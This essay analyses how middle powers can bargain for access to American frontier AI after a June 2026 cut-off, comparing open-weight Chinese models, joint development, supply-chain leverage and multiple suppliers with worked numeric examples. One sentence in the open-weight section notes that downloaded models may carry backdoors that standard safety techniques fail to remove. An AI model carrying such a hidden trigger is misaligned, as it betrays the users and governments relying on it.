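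Allies did matter to some decisions. When officials began restoring access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, they chose only American organisations, although Glasswing already had members in allied countries. This suggests that Washington trusted its allies less than its own companies or gave them a lower priority, but not that it was demanding anything from them.

The episode therefore shows that the United States can cut its allies off from a frontier model within hours, but it is not evidence that Washington wants them to stop developing AI. For the order to work as pressure, Washington would have had to tell allies what they could do to keep their access, as it did when it pressed South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear programmes.

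Cutting off a client for reasons unrelated to its behaviour can even weaken later threats to withdraw access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's access is worth 10 to a client, which would lose it by refusing a demand. If complying guarantees access, the client should concede up to 10. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the protector will cut it off anyway because of a domestic dispute, the client should concede only up to 8. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) made a similar point days after the order, saying that foreign governments might take it as a warning not to build their future on American AI.

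### What China offers

China's main offer to other countries is open-weight models, which neither Beijing nor the developer can take back. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and that Huawei was marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

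In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai, and offered to share China's experience and products with developing countries. These offers do not include military protection, and China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea.

Downloadable models give China much less control over their users than the United States has over users of Mythos. China could still gain some influence, because a developer can stop publishing its newer models, and a country that runs DeepSeek on Huawei's chips or cloud service depends on Huawei for repairs and upgrades. Washington has tried to limit this competition. On the day it dropped the tiered rule, the Commerce Department warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips.

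American controls may also have made open-weight models more attractive. The tiered rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights unless the developer had published them. Harithas argued that this would encourage middle-tier countries to favour open development, to which China contributed the most. Singapore, which the rule put in that tier, has since signed the Pax Silica Declaration and is also building its national AI programme on Qwen.

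## What client states can do instead of accepting the terms

Singapore builds on Qwen, so it has an alternative if Washington cuts off its access to American models or demands too much in return. This helps Singapore even if it never has to rely on that alternative, because a client will refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than its alternative would.

In the worked example of Morrow's trade-off, the client had a welfare of 4 on its own and would concede at most 5.33 units of autonomy for protection that raised its security to 6. If it could join a pact with other weak states instead, the pact would raise its security from 2 to 5 but lower its autonomy from 8 to 5, because the members would make some decisions together. Its welfare in the pact would be √(5 × 5) = 5. To do as well under the protector, it would need to keep 25 / 6, or about 4.17, units of autonomy. The most it would concede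 therefore falls from 5.33 to 8 − 4.17 = 3.83.

The protector would still accept a concession as small as 0.5. If the two sides settle halfway between their limits, the client concedes 2.17 instead of 2.92, even though it never joins the pact. A client whose protector was already asking for only 2 might gain nothing. If a client could reach a welfare above 6.71 elsewhere, it would refuse every deal the protector would accept.

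In practice, clients have four main outside options, and each has its own costs and delays.

| Outside option | Main cost | When it would help | How the protector could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | A lag of months behind the frontier | At once | Make it harder for others to copy its models |
| Joint development | Hundreds of billions of dollars | After several years | Withhold chips and coding tools, or win over some of the members |
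| Leverage over supplies | Lost exports, if the client carries out its threat | At once for a few countries, after years for most | Find other suppliers, or retaliate over trade or defence |
| Several suppliers | Duplicate systems, and distrust from each supplier | As soon as users can switch | Demand exclusivity |

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put released open models more than six months behind, though some lagged by only about three months in certain capabilities. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes some Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain.

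How much a few months' head start matters depends on the use, a point Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed in a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. If an American company discovers a new material a few months before its European rivals, but both need two years to manufacture a product, the head start hardly matters. If AI also speeds up manufacturing, the head start could compound, because the leader would learn from each product before its rivals had built theirs. Many users care more about price. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

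Downloaded weights lose value as newer models appear, and Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, points out that the client depends on developers continuing to publish good ones. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose publication once open-weight models become dangerous enough, and they note that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses. Downloaded models may also contain backdoors. An article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, cites research by Anthropic showing that standard safety techniques fail to remove them.

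Open-weight models already limit what a protector can demand in return for access to AI for everyday uses, though much less for cyberdefence. A client also needs chips to run the models it downloads, and most of the best chips are American.

### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can cut them off or withhold its best models. If they don't, they fall behind. The *Blueprint*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that these countries build a frontier model together. They can share the cost of training it because, unlike the cost of running it, that cost does not grow with the number of users.

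Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they warn that these figures are unreliable. They are more confident about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left home long ago for American companies, and the project would have to persuade many of them to move back.

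Becoming a frontier developer takes more than one cluster and one training run. Leicht estimates that a whole programme would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, including some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By comparison, five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, though much of that pays for serving customers. Under Leicht's plan, members would pay their full, non-refundable shares on the first day so that none could withdraw its money later. A company organised like an American AI lab would then do the work, and each government would deal with it through a single official.

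Leicht thought that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, because chips would be harder to get and the leading companies would be further ahead. European governments have moved slowly. In 2025 the *Blueprint* counted on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender for them only in July 2026, and that the first should start operating around mid-2028. Even on the original schedule, their chips would have covered only about a sixth of Leicht's 3 million.

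The protector could also stop the project, which would need American chips and, at first, probably American coding agents, since engineers without them would work much more slowly. Leicht expects Washington to be less worried about refusing chips to Europe than to China, because Europe could not build its own within five years. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence about Ukraine. Leicht replies partly that Washington might not take the project seriously until the chips were already running. That is optimistic, given that the US government had just cut off every foreign user of two models. Leicht did not expect the project to happen and, at the time of the interview, still preferred closer cooperation with the United States.

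A cheaper version would aim to stay a few months behind the leaders. Leicht objects that it would cost nearly as much as a frontier project and would not help a country whose main fear is the American head start. That test is too strict, because an outside option only has to be good enough to get better terms from the protector. But free Chinese models already provide that leverage. A public model of similar quality would be worth its cost mainly as insurance in case Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, or for uses where a government will not trust Chinese models.

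### Withholding supplies

Some countries already make things that American AI companies need. Brookings lists lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The best-known supplier is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Leicht suggests that a coalition could threaten to limit these supplies, or in an extreme case to sell some of them to China, unless it got chips in return. Brookings advises against such threats because they would provoke the confrontation a coalition should try to avoid.

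A threat of this kind is more believable when the client has more to lose from a cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the client would lose 6 a year by halting its exports, and that frontier access is worth 10 a year to it. If free models are worth 7, the client loses only 3 from a cut-off, and it would not give up 6 to get 3 back. If free models are worth only 1, it loses 9, and halting exports is worthwhile if that has a better than two-in-three chance of restoring access.

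A protector can cut off access to a model within hours, while a halt to equipment exports would slow the building of new chip factories but leave every existing data centre running. American export rules also cover some foreign-made equipment that uses American technology, so Washington could try to block its sale to China. The Netherlands and Japan can make a cut-off painful for the United States in the long run, but they would probably suffer first.

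Most countries do not have a company like ASML and would have to create their leverage. Merchant says an asset gives leverage if the AI industry cannot do without it, has no substitute, and can get it from few other places. By this test, Australia's best asset is its supply of neodymium and praseodymium, metals used in magnets. Australian companies or mines are projected to account for about 68 per cent of processed supply from outside China in 2030. For gallium, which chipmakers need, Australia's share is projected to be 32 per cent, or 55 per cent if a second refinery goes ahead. These projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

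Even so, Merchant thinks a close ally should never threaten to withhold its minerals. Their value to Washington comes largely from Australia's reliability, which a threat would damage. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how Australia would make sure it got anything in return. The research group Forethought similarly advises middle powers to help the United States compete with China in exchange for continued access, and admits that securing the reward is hard.

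### Playing suppliers off against each other

A client can give up less autonomy to one protector if a second is available, even if the second offers worse protection. In Morrow's example, suppose the first protector would raise the client's security to 6, and a rival would raise it to 5 in exchange for 1 unit of autonomy. The client's welfare with the rival would be √(5 × 7) = 5.92, so it would concede at most 2.17 units of autonomy to the first protector. Lake's index of subordination is based on the same idea, since it counts a client's independent allies as a sign of autonomy.

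The first protector can restore the old limit of 5.33 by forbidding the client to deal with the rival, and the United States may be preparing to do something similar. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration and also joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August and described by Brookings, says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not mention China, so it could also cover a joint project among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

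Chinese AI is only a limited alternative for allies. Merchant says that security concerns rule out Chinese systems for Australia's most important uses. A country outside any alliance has more choice, but AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that it would have less if the great powers came to see AI mainly as a military resource, because they would then guard their systems closely in third countries.

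A client can also play American companies off against one another. This protects it from price rises and from a quarrel between one company and the White House, like the one that preceded the June 2026 cut-off, but not from an order that covers every American company.

### When the protector could charge most

The value of all these options depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at Carnegie describe four possible worlds, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap ones. They call fast progress with a large gap Chokepoint World. The table matches their other three names to the combinations they seem to fit best. Its values are invented, and the last column gives the most a client would concede for access.

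| Progress | Gap | Scenario | Best model | Cheap model | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | 20 | 6 | 14 |

A protector could demand the most from its clients in Chokepoint World, where a few American companies have learned to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. American controls also keep China short of chips, so Chinese models fall further behind. Open-weight models are a poor substitute for the leading models, and a joint project has to catch up with leaders whose progress is accelerating. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes an extreme version in which the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, so the leader's advantage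 keeps growing.

However, the protector might not want to provide access. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect American security agencies to push for tight limits on models with much stronger cyber and military abilities than Mythos. The client may then be unable to get access on any terms it would accept. Some allied governments might get access for their own agencies but not for their companies.

The gap in capability also depends on how fast models improve. A competitor three months behind the best model trails it by 3 points if the best model improves by 1 point a month, and by 12 points if it improves by 4. Today's short lag is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the world could move towards Chokepoint World even if open-weight developers took no longer to catch up.

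Carnegie advises looking for leverage in the supply chain, which would help in almost every scenario and would help most in the dangerous ones. But a refinery or a chip-equipment industry takes years to build, so governments have to invest before they know which scenario they will face.

### Negotiated dependence or collective action

Merchant concludes that Australia should stop trying to escape dependence on the United States and instead negotiate the terms of that dependence. One Australian proposal would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on publicly owned "AI factories". Merchant thinks the resulting model would be too weak to replace a frontier model if access were cut off, and would cost more than importing one the rest of the time. By contrast, *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, published in The Strategist after the June cut-off, argues that a foreign off-switch becomes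 a vulnerability once AI runs government services. A weaker model that stays available may be better than none for those services, and Merchant gives this too little weight. But a free open-weight model running on Australian computers would serve much the same purpose.

Merchant's plan has three parts. A Technology Prosperity Deal, a political commitment between the two governments, would recognise Australia as exempt from export controls on frontier models, much as the AUKUS defence partnership gave it licence-free trade in many weapons. The leading AI companies would agree to provide Australia with models as good as those Americans get, as soon as Americans get them. Australia would also grant planning approval for American data centres only in return for guaranteed computing capacity for sensitive uses.

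Leicht favours a similar exchange of data centres for access, but would make the deals with companies first. An unrelated dispute can hold up a deal between governments, as when the United States brought food safety standards into talks on its technology agreement with Britain in December 2025. A company that relies on a client's data centres would have a reason to lobby Washington on the client's behalf. Leicht thinks a country would have to provide about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years to attract such a company.

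These terms would protect against only some dangers. A promise of equal treatment would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic shut it off for Americans too. The deals do not improve the client's alternatives if it is cut off, but they give the United States more to lose from cutting it off. That may be enough while Washington wants Australian minerals and land, though Merchant concedes that none of Australia's assets yet gives it the leverage it needs. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, criticizes Leicht's version of this strategy more harshly, arguing that tying European industry to American AI companies would only deepen those companies' hold on it.

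Brookings wants middle powers to concentrate together on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and transport, rather than build a rival to the best American models. Buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the expensive parts, such as computing power and large training runs. The plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European programmes can supply tens of billions. Brookings would close part of the gap with government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, and half a per cent of that would equal the €10 billion of public money planned for the gigafactories.

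The proposal is more realistic than a $500 billion frontier project, but it would do little for cyberdefence, where a protector's leverage is probably greatest. It would also be vulnerable to American pressure. Noetra, the Japanese venture that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and expects its first major model around 2028. Brookings says Washington might restrict chips, impose tariffs or use its security ties to discourage members, and recommends stockpiling chips and making software easy to move between suppliers.

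The larger problem is keeping the group together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier access is worth 10 a year to each of five clients and free models are worth 2. A joint project would be worth 6 to each, but it needs at least four members. While the project exists, the protector can charge each client at most 4, or 20 in total. If the protector offers two clients access for 3, they leave and the project fails. It can then charge the other three up to 8 each, collecting 3 + 3 + 24 = 30, and can later raise the price for the first two as well.

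Izumikawa found that Cold War clients in Asia with strong ties to Washington had less interest in ties with one another. Leicht expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to stay out of a joint frontier project at first because they are still fairly satisfied with their American relationships. But Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation and urges Britain to lead it. Brookings proposes holding members together by giving them access to shared computers and models only while they keep contributing.

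A country could follow both strategies by signing an access agreement with the United States and buying industrial AI jointly with its neighbours. An exclusivity clause like the one in the draft State Department letter would prevent this. Clients should resist that term more than most others, because giving up other partners now would also weaken their position in every later negotiation.
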